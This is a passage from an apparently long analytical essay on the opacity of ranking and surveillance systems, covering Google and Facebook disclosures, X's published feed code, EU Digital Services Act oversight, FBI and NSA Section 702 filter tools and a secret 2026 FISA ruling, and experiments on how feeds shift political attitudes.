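An appeals court could still undo this. Google argues that it won customers on merit, that Apple was free to choose another search engine, and that AI companies such as OpenAI shouldn't receive search data in any case. The Justice Department and most of the states have appealed too (Verdict, *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*). They want the court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

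The committee has told Mehta that Google could supply search results to AI companies while preventing "grounding", the practice of basing a chatbot's answers on retrieved pages. Koenig reported this advice in November in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026).

The other large disclosure happened by accident in the spring of 2024, when internal documentation for Google's search software appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Two search marketing specialists, Rand Fishkin and Mike King, published analyses of it that May. The documentation described more than 14,000 attributes that the software could store about pages, sites and links. These included counts of good and bad clicks, and a measure called "siteAuthority", although Google's staff had denied using any overall authority score for websites. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but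 warned that people could misread them out of context.

The warning was self-interested but fair. The documents list attributes without weights, and they don't show how the search engine combines the attributes or which ones it still uses. Their evidence on clicks is solid because it agrees with the sworn testimony. The evidence on siteAuthority is weaker, since an attribute's existence doesn't show whether or how much it affects ranking.

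### What Facebook's engineers could not say

Google's engineers could explain a good deal about its systems once a court required them to. Two disclosures about Facebook in 2022 concerned things its own staff didn't know.

In April of that year the technology site Motherboard published a memo that privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising group had written in 2021. The engineers warned that the company lacked adequate control over how its systems used data, and couldn't confidently promise regulators that it wouldn't use a particular kind of data for a particular purpose. They compared the problem to pouring ink into a lake and then trying to get it back into the bottle. Facebook replied that the memo didn't describe its extensive processes for complying with privacy law.

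A month before the memo came out, two senior Facebook engineers had answered questions at a hearing in a lawsuit over the sharing of users' data. A court-appointed expert asked where the company stored everything it held about a user. One engineer said he didn't believe any single person could answer that, and that finding out would take a significant team effort. The Intercept, a news site, reported on the transcript that September. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it was no surprise that one engineer couldn't locate every piece of information in such a sophisticated system.

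Meta had a point about the testimony. A large hospital probably has no single person who could list every place that holds a patient's details either, though a team could compile the list. A company being sued also has some reason to make a search for records sound difficult.

The memo is better evidence because its authors were writing for colleagues and described a weakness of the whole company. But they wanted the company to invest in a remedy, so they had a reason to stress the problem.

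The trouble at Facebook came mainly from the last of Danaher's three obstacles, many teams building on one another's work over many years. A company can reduce this kind of opacity by mapping its data and labelling each item with its permitted uses. This is slow and expensive, but it doesn't require interpreting a neural network.

Being unable to trace data also matters for control. If a legislature banned the use of health information in choosing adverts, managers could sincerely order their systems to comply and still not know whether they had, since the information might have reached a model by a route nobody had recorded. But both disclosures were only about data, and a company that can't trace its data can still change how much its feed rewards replies. The disclosures therefore give some support to a narrower version of Dyson's claim that no one is at the controls. Facebook's staff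 had lost track of part of their own system, and they responded by spending money to repair it.

### What X's published code leaves out

X has voluntarily published more of its ranking software than its rivals have. The first release, in March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, showed where the feed found posts, how it filtered them and how it combined its predictions. Readers soon noticed that the code labelled posts written by Elon Musk, the company's owner. The company said it used the label only for measurement, and removed it.

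The release left out the company's training data and its models' *parameters*, the millions of numbers that turn information about a post and a user into a prediction. Without them, an outsider can read how the software adds up the predictions but can't reproduce the predictions themselves.

In January 2026, X published a new system in which the Grok-based model replaced most of the hand-written rules. The release again gave the formula for adding up predicted responses, but not the weights X puts on them. Those weights can determine the outcome, as the table shows using the invented example of the holiday photo and the provocative remark. The first row uses the 2023 weights, and the second lowers only the two weights for replies.

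| | Holiday photo | Provocative remark |
|---|---|---|
| Reply counts 27, answered reply counts 75 | 0.234 | 0.725 |
| Reply counts 3, answered reply counts 8 | 0.186 | 0.111 |

The photo now ranks higher, although the published formula hasn't changed. Someone with only the code couldn't tell which of the two feeds X was running.

The newer code also reveals less about how the feed behaves, so X could publish all of it and still disclose less than it did in 2023. When engineers write rules by hand, a reader can find a rule that favours videos, say, and object to it. But if a model learns the same preference from users' behaviour, the preference is somewhere in the model's parameters, and the code contains only instructions for training and running the model. Publishing the parameters as well would let outsiders run experiments like the inspector's, with the same difficulties.

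Publishing the code also does not prove that X runs it. To check that, someone needs access to the live system or to records of what it showed people.

### Inspection by law

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets regulators and independent auditors examine how the companies' systems work. Every platform that recommends content must state the main criteria in plain language. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, assess the risks their systems pose to society, and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can demand explanations of their algorithms and fine the companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

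The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Auditors can see internal documents and question staff, so they can learn much that is hidden from outsiders. But the company chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor judges whether the company has met its obligations, so a platform could pass by showing that it had properly assessed the risks of its feed, even if neither it nor the auditor could explain why one post outranked another.

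Article 40 of the Act is a more promising way to reduce opacity. It lets researchers investigating risks to society study public posts and, since October 2025, apply through national regulators for data that platforms don't publish. With records of what a feed showed and to whom, a researcher could count how often provocative remarks ranked highest and check whether that changed when the company adjusted its ranking. She could do this without understanding the model, just as doctors can establish in a trial that a drug works before anyone knows how. Companies can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, so some information will stay hidden.

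In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain even public data. That December it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The Commission objected to X's sale of blue "verified" badges without meaningful checks on the buyers, to defects in its public archive of adverts, and to its barriers to researchers, including a ban on collecting public posts automatically. X has challenged the decision in court.

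The Commission therefore fined X for keeping outsiders from the data they would need to check what its ranking code did, even though X had published the code. The Commission did not rule in that decision on the ranking itself, which it had been investigating separately since 2023. In January 2026 it extended that investigation to X's switch to a feed based on Grok.

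## What secrecy hides in the intelligence agencies' systems

The European Commission could fine X for shutting researchers out, but no outside researcher has a comparable right to study the NSA's software. An employee who describes that software without permission can go to prison. The government can also classify the court rulings and legal arguments that govern the software.

### Layers of secrecy

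The agencies classify the programmes themselves. Snowden is the only reason the public has heard of SKYNET, TURBINE and MonsterMind, NSA systems that automated parts of targeting, hacking and cyber defence.

The FISA Court's opinions also start out secret. Federal law gives the government 180 days to declassify an important opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. Even then, officials black out a good deal. When they released a November 2020 opinion five months later, they removed even the number of surveillance plans the court had reviewed, according to Lawfare's *Summary*.

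The government can also keep its interpretation of a law secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, whose text was public, let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the FISA Court secretly accepted that phone companies' records of all their customers' calls were relevant. Senator Ron Wyden knew this from his work on the Senate Intelligence Committee but wasn't free to explain it. He warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government interpreted the act. Snowden revealed the interpretation two years later. There may now be another secret interpretation. The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026) quotes an April 2026 post in which Representative Thomas Massie said he had just seen a letter from Wyden "describing a secret government interpretation of FISA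 law".

Federal agencies must publish a yearly list of how they use AI, but a White House memorandum of April 2025 exempts the intelligence agencies and national security systems elsewhere in government. A citizen can therefore look up how the Department of Agriculture uses AI, but not whether the NSA uses it to score people's contacts.

Public records requests sometimes get past these barriers. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, sued for records of the FBI's violations of Section 702. The FBI finished reviewing the material by 23 March 2026, then held it for more than two weeks while Congress debated renewing Section 702, and withheld 14 pages entirely. The NSA has kept some documents secret for far longer. In August 2026, a federal appeals court let the agency withhold a report on the 1967 attack on the USS Liberty, an American spy ship (Bublé, 2026, *9th Circ. Says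 Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA*).

### Who can look inside

Several bodies see secret material. The FISA Court reviews it each year and must appoint outside advisers for that review. Justice Department lawyers audit every search the FBI records as a search for an American. The FBI also has its own auditing office, but the department's inspector general found in October 2025 that the office was understaffed and that the FBI was folding it into another division. Members of Congress can read some of the court's opinions, but they can't tell voters what is in them.

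The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was meant to be the independent check, and it can examine classified programmes and publish its findings. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, without which it can't start new projects. President Trump dismissed its three Democrats in January 2025, which left one Republican. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that a judge overturned the dismissals that May, but in April 2026 the board still had one member. The board had lost its quorum before, and The Intercept (2017) described members rushing to finish classified reports ahead of that loss.

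The board's staff published a report on Section 702 in April 2026. They supported the programme and worried that FBI agents had become too reluctant to search the data for Americans. In Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the board no longer had the independence or the several members that Congress had designed it to have. The staff may still be right about the programme, but nobody was left on the board to write a dissent.

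### When a filter is a search

The 2026 dispute began with a feature that looks harmless. In the invented case from earlier, a man abroad is buying missile parts and emails a cousin in Ohio. An FBI agent who wants to search the Section 702 database for the cousin must first write down specific facts suggesting the search will find foreign intelligence. A supervisor or lawyer must also approve the search, unless lives are at risk. The FBI must then record the search so the Justice Department can check it.

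Suppose the agent searches for the man abroad instead. He is a foreigner, so these extra rules don't apply. The screen shows his messages and a list of everyone who has corresponded with him, with how often each name appears. The agent clicks on the cousin's name and reads the cousin's emails. The agent has now singled out an American and read his messages without writing down a reason or asking anyone, though it feels like sorting a spreadsheet.

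The FBI had a tool much like this, called the "participants filter". According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which the government released in redacted form, Justice Department lawyers found that clicking on a participant ran a new search of the raw data for that person's account, rather than just rearranging earlier results. The lawyers had no historical records to help them judge whether those searches had been proper, and they had the FBI switch the tool off.

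Unrecorded searches aren't counted in the yearly total or checked in audits. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a supporter's summary of the oversight board's staff report, recorded FBI searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a group that wants a warrant requirement, argues that the true 2024 total is probably unknowable. There would have to be about 50,000 unrecorded filter searches a year to offset the whole fall, which seems unlikely. But if agents were already using the filter in 2023, the 2023 total is also too low.

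The compliance rate is more fragile. An official fact sheet, ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), says that 98.9% of the FBI's reviewed searches for Americans followed the rules. If that rate applied to all 7,400 recorded searches, about 81 of them would have broken the rules. Suppose agents also made 2,000 unrecorded searches with a filter, a number invented for this example:

| Unrecorded searches | True compliance rate | Published rate |
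|---|---|---|
| All justified | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Half justified | 88.5% | 98.9% |
| None justified | 77.9% | 98.9% |

The published figure stays the same whatever the agents did with the filter.

An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate in one office. The court's 2025 opinion lists audits of 17 FBI field divisions, in which 171 of 19,364 searches (0.9%) failed the standard. In one division, 46 of 396 (11.6%) failed. The totals also need careful interpretation because the FBI counts a repeated search only once, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

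### Errors the agencies' own staff missed

Like the filter, an FBI system had effects that went unnoticed. It automatically attached labels to intercepted messages. The deletion software treated any labelled message as one that a person had reviewed, and so could keep it longer than the rules allowed. One label was meant for empty messages, but the system sometimes put it on messages that weren't empty. The FBI couldn't work out how much it had wrongly kept, because it couldn't tell which labels came from people and which from the software. The court thought the intrusion on privacy was probably small.

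A much larger error apparently came from a software update in November 2020, which stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats that had no attachments. As a result, the FBI improperly kept 72,391,011 items, some of them collected under other parts of the surveillance law.

An NSA system automatically searched Section 702 messages for identifiers that analysts had chosen under a presidential order that defines foreign intelligence more broadly than Section 702 does. Nobody confirmed that each search met the Section 702 standard. When the court asked whether the NSA could suspend the searches, the government answered that suspension would "significantly degrade" the agency's reporting. The government later concluded that the searches complied. The court found that this conclusion was not fully supported and demanded more information, but it approved the year's collection.

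The NSA's phone-records programme had gone wrong in a similar way. In 2009 the agency admitted to the FISA Court that its software had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the legal standard. It also said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. The public learned this in 2013, when the government declassified the documents after Snowden's leak.

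These cases resemble the Facebook engineers' trouble in tracing their own data. They are better evidence for Dyson's claim that nobody is at the controls than anything in his essay, since software did things its owners didn't want or notice, in one case tens of millions of times. But they don't meet the test for autonomous control, because people could correct each fault once they found it. The NSA's answer about suspension comes closest to meeting it, because an agency that depends on an automated search has a reason to resist switching it off. However, the court hadn't ordered the NSA to switch the search off.

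### The ruling of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 a FISA Court judge approved another year of collection and objected to filter tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies were using. The opinion is still secret, so the public has only second-hand information about it, some of it better supported than the rest.

The evidence that the court objected is fairly strong. One person familiar with the matter described the objection to the trade publication Nextgov/FCW for *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). Its reporters also obtained unclassified official talking points, which said the court had found that the approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". Wyden, who had access to the ruling, warned colleagues of "major compliance problems", and Massie wrote that the ruling raised serious concerns about the FBI. Both men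 favour tighter limits on the programme, but members who disagree with them can read the same ruling.

The details come from the *New York Times*, which reported in April that the judge counted narrowing results to one American's messages as a search for that American and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. Nextgov/FCW couldn't independently confirm this.

It is also unclear which tools the judge meant. *WIRED* reported that the FBI had restored the participants filter after the Justice Department approved changes to it, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026). The oversight board's staff wrote that each use of the filter now counts as several searches. The Brennan Center, relying on press reports, says the FBI was using another similar tool without following the rules, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. It says the NSA and CIA had such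 tools too. These accounts could all be true if there are several tools.

The court reviews the programme as a whole, so it could object and still approve. It can find fault with how agencies search messages and let them keep collecting more while they fix the problem. It was similarly patient with the NSA's automated searches in 2025.

The government's public statements didn't change. Versions of the fact sheet dated two and eight days after the ruling included the 98.9% figure. None of seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which draws on *WIRED*'s reporting. FBI director Kash Patel later told a hearing that the bureau's searches were over 99% compliant "per the FISA Court itself", Homeland Security Newswire reports. If the press accounts are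 right, that figure excludes the searches the court objected to.

The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked the government to publish the opinion by 15 May, but it didn't. In July Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he expected to release it before the legal deadline of 13 September. The government missed that deadline too. A year earlier, it had released the court's March 2025 opinion two days before the deadline (ODNI (2025)).

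On 26 October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to Blanche and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They accused the administration of breaking the law and asked it to name, by 6 November, the officials responsible. EPIC, a privacy group, had requested the opinion in October and received no response, so it sued on 24 November. By then the opinion was 72 days late. The Justice Department had reportedly appealed against the ruling in the spring, but no outcome was public by late October.

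The lapse of Section 702 had little to do with the filters. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, after Democrats refused to support one while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence. The provision expired the next day, but collection continued under a transition rule. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that orders issued before the repeal stay in force until they expire, and that the court keeps its power to supervise them. Unless Congress acts before the orders expire in March 2027, the government will then generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

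According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Clayton testified in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced collection, though he wanted a quick renewal in case internet companies stopped cooperating. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that some supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Congress could therefore restore the law before the public has read the ruling.

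### Phone records that led almost nowhere

Secrecy can hide a programme's failures as well as its abuses. The bulk collection of phone records is the best-documented example because the oversight board, when it still had five members, examined it from the inside.

After the 2013 leak, officials defended the NSA's surveillance by listing 54 terrorism cases in which they said it had helped. Twelve involved the phone records the agency collected in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied the classified details and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a man who sent money to a Somali militant group. He wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the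 FBI might have found him anyway. Two of the board's five members considered the majority's measure of usefulness too narrow.

In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a system in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those of suspects and their contacts. The board reported in 2020 that this had cost about $100 million over four years. The NSA had produced 15 intelligence reports from it. Only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have, and one of those led to an investigation. The companies had also sent records that the NSA had no right to receive, and the agency gave up the programme in 2019.

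Dyson feared a state that could use such links to work out what people were thinking. The NSA collected an enormous number of links but got very little from them, much as advertisers have paid for targeting that added few sales. The collection was still intrusive, because the agency held records of innocent people's calls. While the programme was secret, outsiders couldn't test officials' claims of success or learn that they had less to fear from the analysis than they might have thought.

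Section 702 seems to be much more useful than the phone records, and the same board judged it valuable in another report in 2014. Almost two-thirds of the President's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained information from it, according to the staff report. That shows how much officials use the material, though not how often it changes what they do. The staff also learned that searches for information about Americans had helped to stop threats to lives and infrastructure, which is closer to the test that the phone records failed.

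### The agencies' case for secrecy

Section 702 illustrates Clapper's worry that openness helps adversaries avoid surveillance. A secret FISA Court ruling found that some kinds of communications company didn't have to hand over messages, and in 2024 Congress widened the law to cover them. If the government had named those companies at the time of the ruling, a missile buyer would have known which services he could safely use to send messages. Knowing where the gaps are is different from knowing that you may be under surveillance, so this point isn't answered by Dyson's reply that serious adversaries already assume someone is watching.

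The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rules on searching Americans' messages. A foreign target learns nothing useful from knowing whether a system logs an FBI agent's click. The government's conduct suggests this too, since in 2025 it published a description of the participants filter and blacked out only the system's name. It could presumably release the 2026 opinion with similar redactions, or publish a summary, as the law allows.

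A British tribunal recently made a similar distinction. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that the Home Office had refused to confirm that it had ordered Apple to weaken its encryption, although the order was already public knowledge. The tribunal rejected the claim that confirming the order would damage national security, but accepted that disclosing all the details was a separate matter.

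Secret systems do have supervisors, as officials also argue, but supervisors can check only what they know about. The Justice Department found out about the participants filter in August 2024, when FBI agents were already using it.

### Insiders and leaks

Insiders have discovered a great deal. Justice Department lawyers uncovered the participants filter and got it switched off. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an article on the website wiki.krisyotam.com, reports that earlier reviews had found more than 278,000 improper searches by FBI staff between 2020 and early 2022. They searched for people including protesters, journalists and donors to a congressional campaign. These findings led to new rules, but the public heard about the searches only in 2023.

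Inside oversight worked less well when the insiders had accepted the programme's legal basis. FISA Court judges repeatedly renewed the phone-records programme, and the congressional committees knew about it. The court caught the NSA breaking the programme's rules in 2009, but it took a leak to start a public debate about whether the programme should exist. The leak also allowed people outside the secret system to challenge the programme, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised it.

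A judge found the problem described in the March 2026 ruling, and unnamed people told reporters about it. According to The American Prospect (2026), the public knows only because of the press that surveillance could continue into 2027 whatever Congress did. But the public can't read the ruling itself. The leak revealed only a few sentences from it, chosen by people whose motives the public doesn't know.

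Neither route can recover information that the agencies never recorded. Unless the FBI finds logs that the Justice Department didn't have, nobody will be able to say how many Americans' messages its agents opened using the participants filter.

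## How far ranking and recommendation change what people think and do

Researchers have tested rankings much as Facebook tests adverts, by comparing random groups of users, but they measure opinions and votes as well as purchases. The first large experiments needed a company's cooperation, but several recent ones instead used a browser extension that rearranges a feed before the user sees it.

### Early experiments on Facebook

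*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports the results of an experiment on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Nearly everyone in the experiment saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feed, with photos of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. One small random group saw the reminder without the photos, and another saw no reminder.

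The version without photos had no effect on turnout. The one with photos directly produced about 60,000 extra votes, according to UC San Diego, where some of the researchers worked. That is about one vote for every thousand people who saw it. The researchers estimated that it led to another 280,000 votes among those people's friends. In *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues found another significant rise in voting when Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election.

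The test of Facebook's voting reminder showed that what a platform puts at the top of the page can slightly change what people do away from the screen. The reminder affected whether people voted and didn't favour any party. Facebook's staff wrote it and decided where it went, so this wasn't a test of a ranking system.

In a second experiment, Facebook did change which posts people saw, leaving some emotional posts out of the feeds of 689,003 users for one week in 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) found in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that people who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, a difference of about one word in a thousand. Even this small difference may not reflect a change of mood, since a person might hold back a cheerful post when everyone else seems gloomy. Facebook hadn't told these users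 about the experiment, and PNAS, which had published the study, ran an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that noted questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out.

### Search results, videos and written answers

The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson reported much larger effects in 2015. In their experiments, participants read short descriptions of political candidates and said whom they would vote for, then looked the candidates up on a mock search engine and chose again. For most participants, the order of the results secretly favoured one candidate. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, the five experiments involved 4,556 people in the United States and India, and biased results could shift the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters. The highest figures came from particular demographic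 groups.

These percentages are easy to misread because they measure growth in the number of people who favoured a candidate, not the share of the whole group who switched. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, which the group published in 2022, biased results raised the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate by 44.1% in one group of 208. If 100 people out of 200 preferred her before the search, about 144 would prefer her afterwards, a net change of 22% of the group. That is still very large by the standards of political persuasion. People's average impression of the favoured candidate fell slightly, from 7.1 to 6.9, while their impression of her rival fell from 7.1 to 4.4, presumably because the top pages criticised him.

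*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports that in one experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, only 8.6% noticed the bias in the search results, and their opinions shifted even further than those of the other participants.

But Epstein and Robertson invented these rankings, and the experiments contain no evidence that Google orders its results this way. Most of the American participants were judging candidates in an Australian election, which they knew almost nothing about. Voters in a real campaign have other sources of information, and many have already decided. So the experiments show how a search engine's owner might sway uninformed voters by rigging the results.

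Audits of real searches give much less cause for alarm. Robertson later helped record what Google showed users around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The news sites people chose to visit were more partisan than the ones Google had shown them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of Google's search engine and YouTube have found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which software shows people only what they already agree with.

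Annie Chen and colleagues recorded what a sample of Americans watched on YouTube in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group of people who already held resentful views about race and gender, and who often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such videos to anyone else. This doesn't fit well with the story of YouTube leading a viewer from Trump rallies to white supremacist rants. But the company had changed its recommender system in 2019 to reduce such suggestions, so the study can't show how often YouTube led viewers to extremist videos before then.

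Search engines now also write answers, and so far there is more evidence about how these affect clicking than about how they affect opinions. In *The Answer Bot Effect*, researchers placed a box with a biased answer above biased search results. The favoured candidate's gain was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but people who saw the box opened 21% fewer results.

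That experiment predates the AI-written summaries that Google now puts above many results, but the Pew Research Center found a similar pattern among real users in 2025. Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that produced an AI summary and in 15% of those that didn't. Pew didn't assign the summaries at random, and the questions that trigger them may need less reading. If the summaries do cause the drop, a mistake or bias in a summary will matter more than the same fault in a single result, because fewer people will look at anything else.

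### Facebook's feed in the 2020 election

The largest test of a working feed took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta let outside academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of their usual one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

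The volunteers used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political posts. But the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in *affective polarisation*, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. Companion experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed people less from sources that shared their politics, also had no detectable effect on polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes another experiment, in which removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates.

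The feed experiments found no detectable effect on polarisation, but they could detect only changes of roughly 0.03 *standard deviations* or more. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and about two-thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average. The experiments ruled out much larger effects over those weeks, but they could easily have missed smaller ones.

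The comparison was also flawed because the ordinary feed in the experiment was not the one people normally had. After the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original paper didn't mention these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used separate data from Meta and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period.

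The change matters most for Guess and colleagues' finding that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ordinary feed than of the chronological one. If the chronological feed contained 100 such posts, an ordinary feed of the same length contained about 59. Undoing a 24% fall would raise the 59 to about 78. On these figures, without the emergency measures the ordinary feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but the difference would have been about half as large.

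This is a rough correction. It assumes the measures caused the whole fall and were in force throughout the experiment, although they began partway through. The two studies also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues point out that false election stories may have been spreading unusually fast, in which case the measures' effect was larger than 24%.

Nobody can make a similar correction for polarisation. If the emergency measures made the ordinary feed calmer during the experiment, comparing it with a chronological feed in a normal month might give a different result. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, calls for Meta to disclose more about them. The public still doesn't know the timing or effect of most of the 63 changes.

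### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Science*) tested the effect of changing only participants' exposure to one type of post. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which identified posts showing at least four of eight warning signs, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. The extension then moved those posts far down the feed or, in a parallel experiment, added more of them.

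In a ten-day experiment in the summer of 2024, an extension changed how many hostile posts people saw in their social media feeds, after leaving the feeds alone for the first three days. The 1,256 people who finished the experiment rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party, from 0 to 100. Compared with their control groups, those who saw far fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer at the end, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny.

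Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience.

The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their political opponents, but not that X's own ranking makes people more hostile, because the researchers chose which posts to move. Their data are ambiguous on this. Political posts got more likes and reposts than other posts, so a system that maximises engagement would probably promote them. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones.

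*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. It randomly gave 9,386 people either the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults, and another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

Together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 degrees. This is about the smallest effect the 2020 experiments could have detected, so the two sets of results don't really conflict. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 19 seconds a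 day more on X. These small changes might encourage managers who fear that a calmer feed will drive users away, although participants also reported slightly worse experiences.

The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effect. Many people also dropped out, leaving only 3,739 responses to the last survey, though the researchers found no sign that this skewed the comparison.

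### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. X let people choose between the two, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of starting to use the algorithm as well as stopping.

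The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who kept the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

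Only the changes in the first column are statistically significant. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Democrats barely moved, so the effect came mostly from Republicans and independents.

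The content of the feeds may explain this result. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were only 3% more likely. Posts from news organisations were 58% less likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more likely.

People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow conservative activists. The researchers found that a chronological feed would show these users 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it showed people who had never switched. So a user who later turned the algorithm off would still see posts from the accounts it had introduced. This could explain why switching it off had no effect, and perhaps why the 2020 Facebook experiment, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on attitudes.

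The result may also reflect who had chosen a chronological feed. These people were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got similar results. But people who avoid an algorithm may also differ in ways a survey doesn't record, and may react more strongly when it is turned back on. Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, so the main finding rests on a fairly small group on one platform in one summer.

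### What the trials cannot see

No trial has run for as many years as most people have spent on these platforms. In a smaller audit of X, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality (2024)*, each user spent one week on the algorithmic feed and one on the chronological feed. Switching feeds changed the news they saw much more than their perceptions of it. Perceptions may take longer to change, or they may be hard to change at all. Short trials can also overstate an effect. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the anger and sadness had disappeared within days.

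A study's findings also depend on which questions it asks. Americans rarely change party in seven weeks, but they may not yet have a firm opinion about a new criminal investigation. A study that asks only about party loyalty could therefore miss a change in what people think about the news.

A harder problem is that people in the two groups can influence each other. In the 2010 voting experiment, a person who saw no reminder might still vote because a friend had seen one. This makes the groups more alike, so comparing them understates the reminder's effect. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found such spillovers in Facebook posts. Rain made people's posts gloomier, as well as the posts of their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. For each person the rain affected directly, it indirectly affected one or two others.

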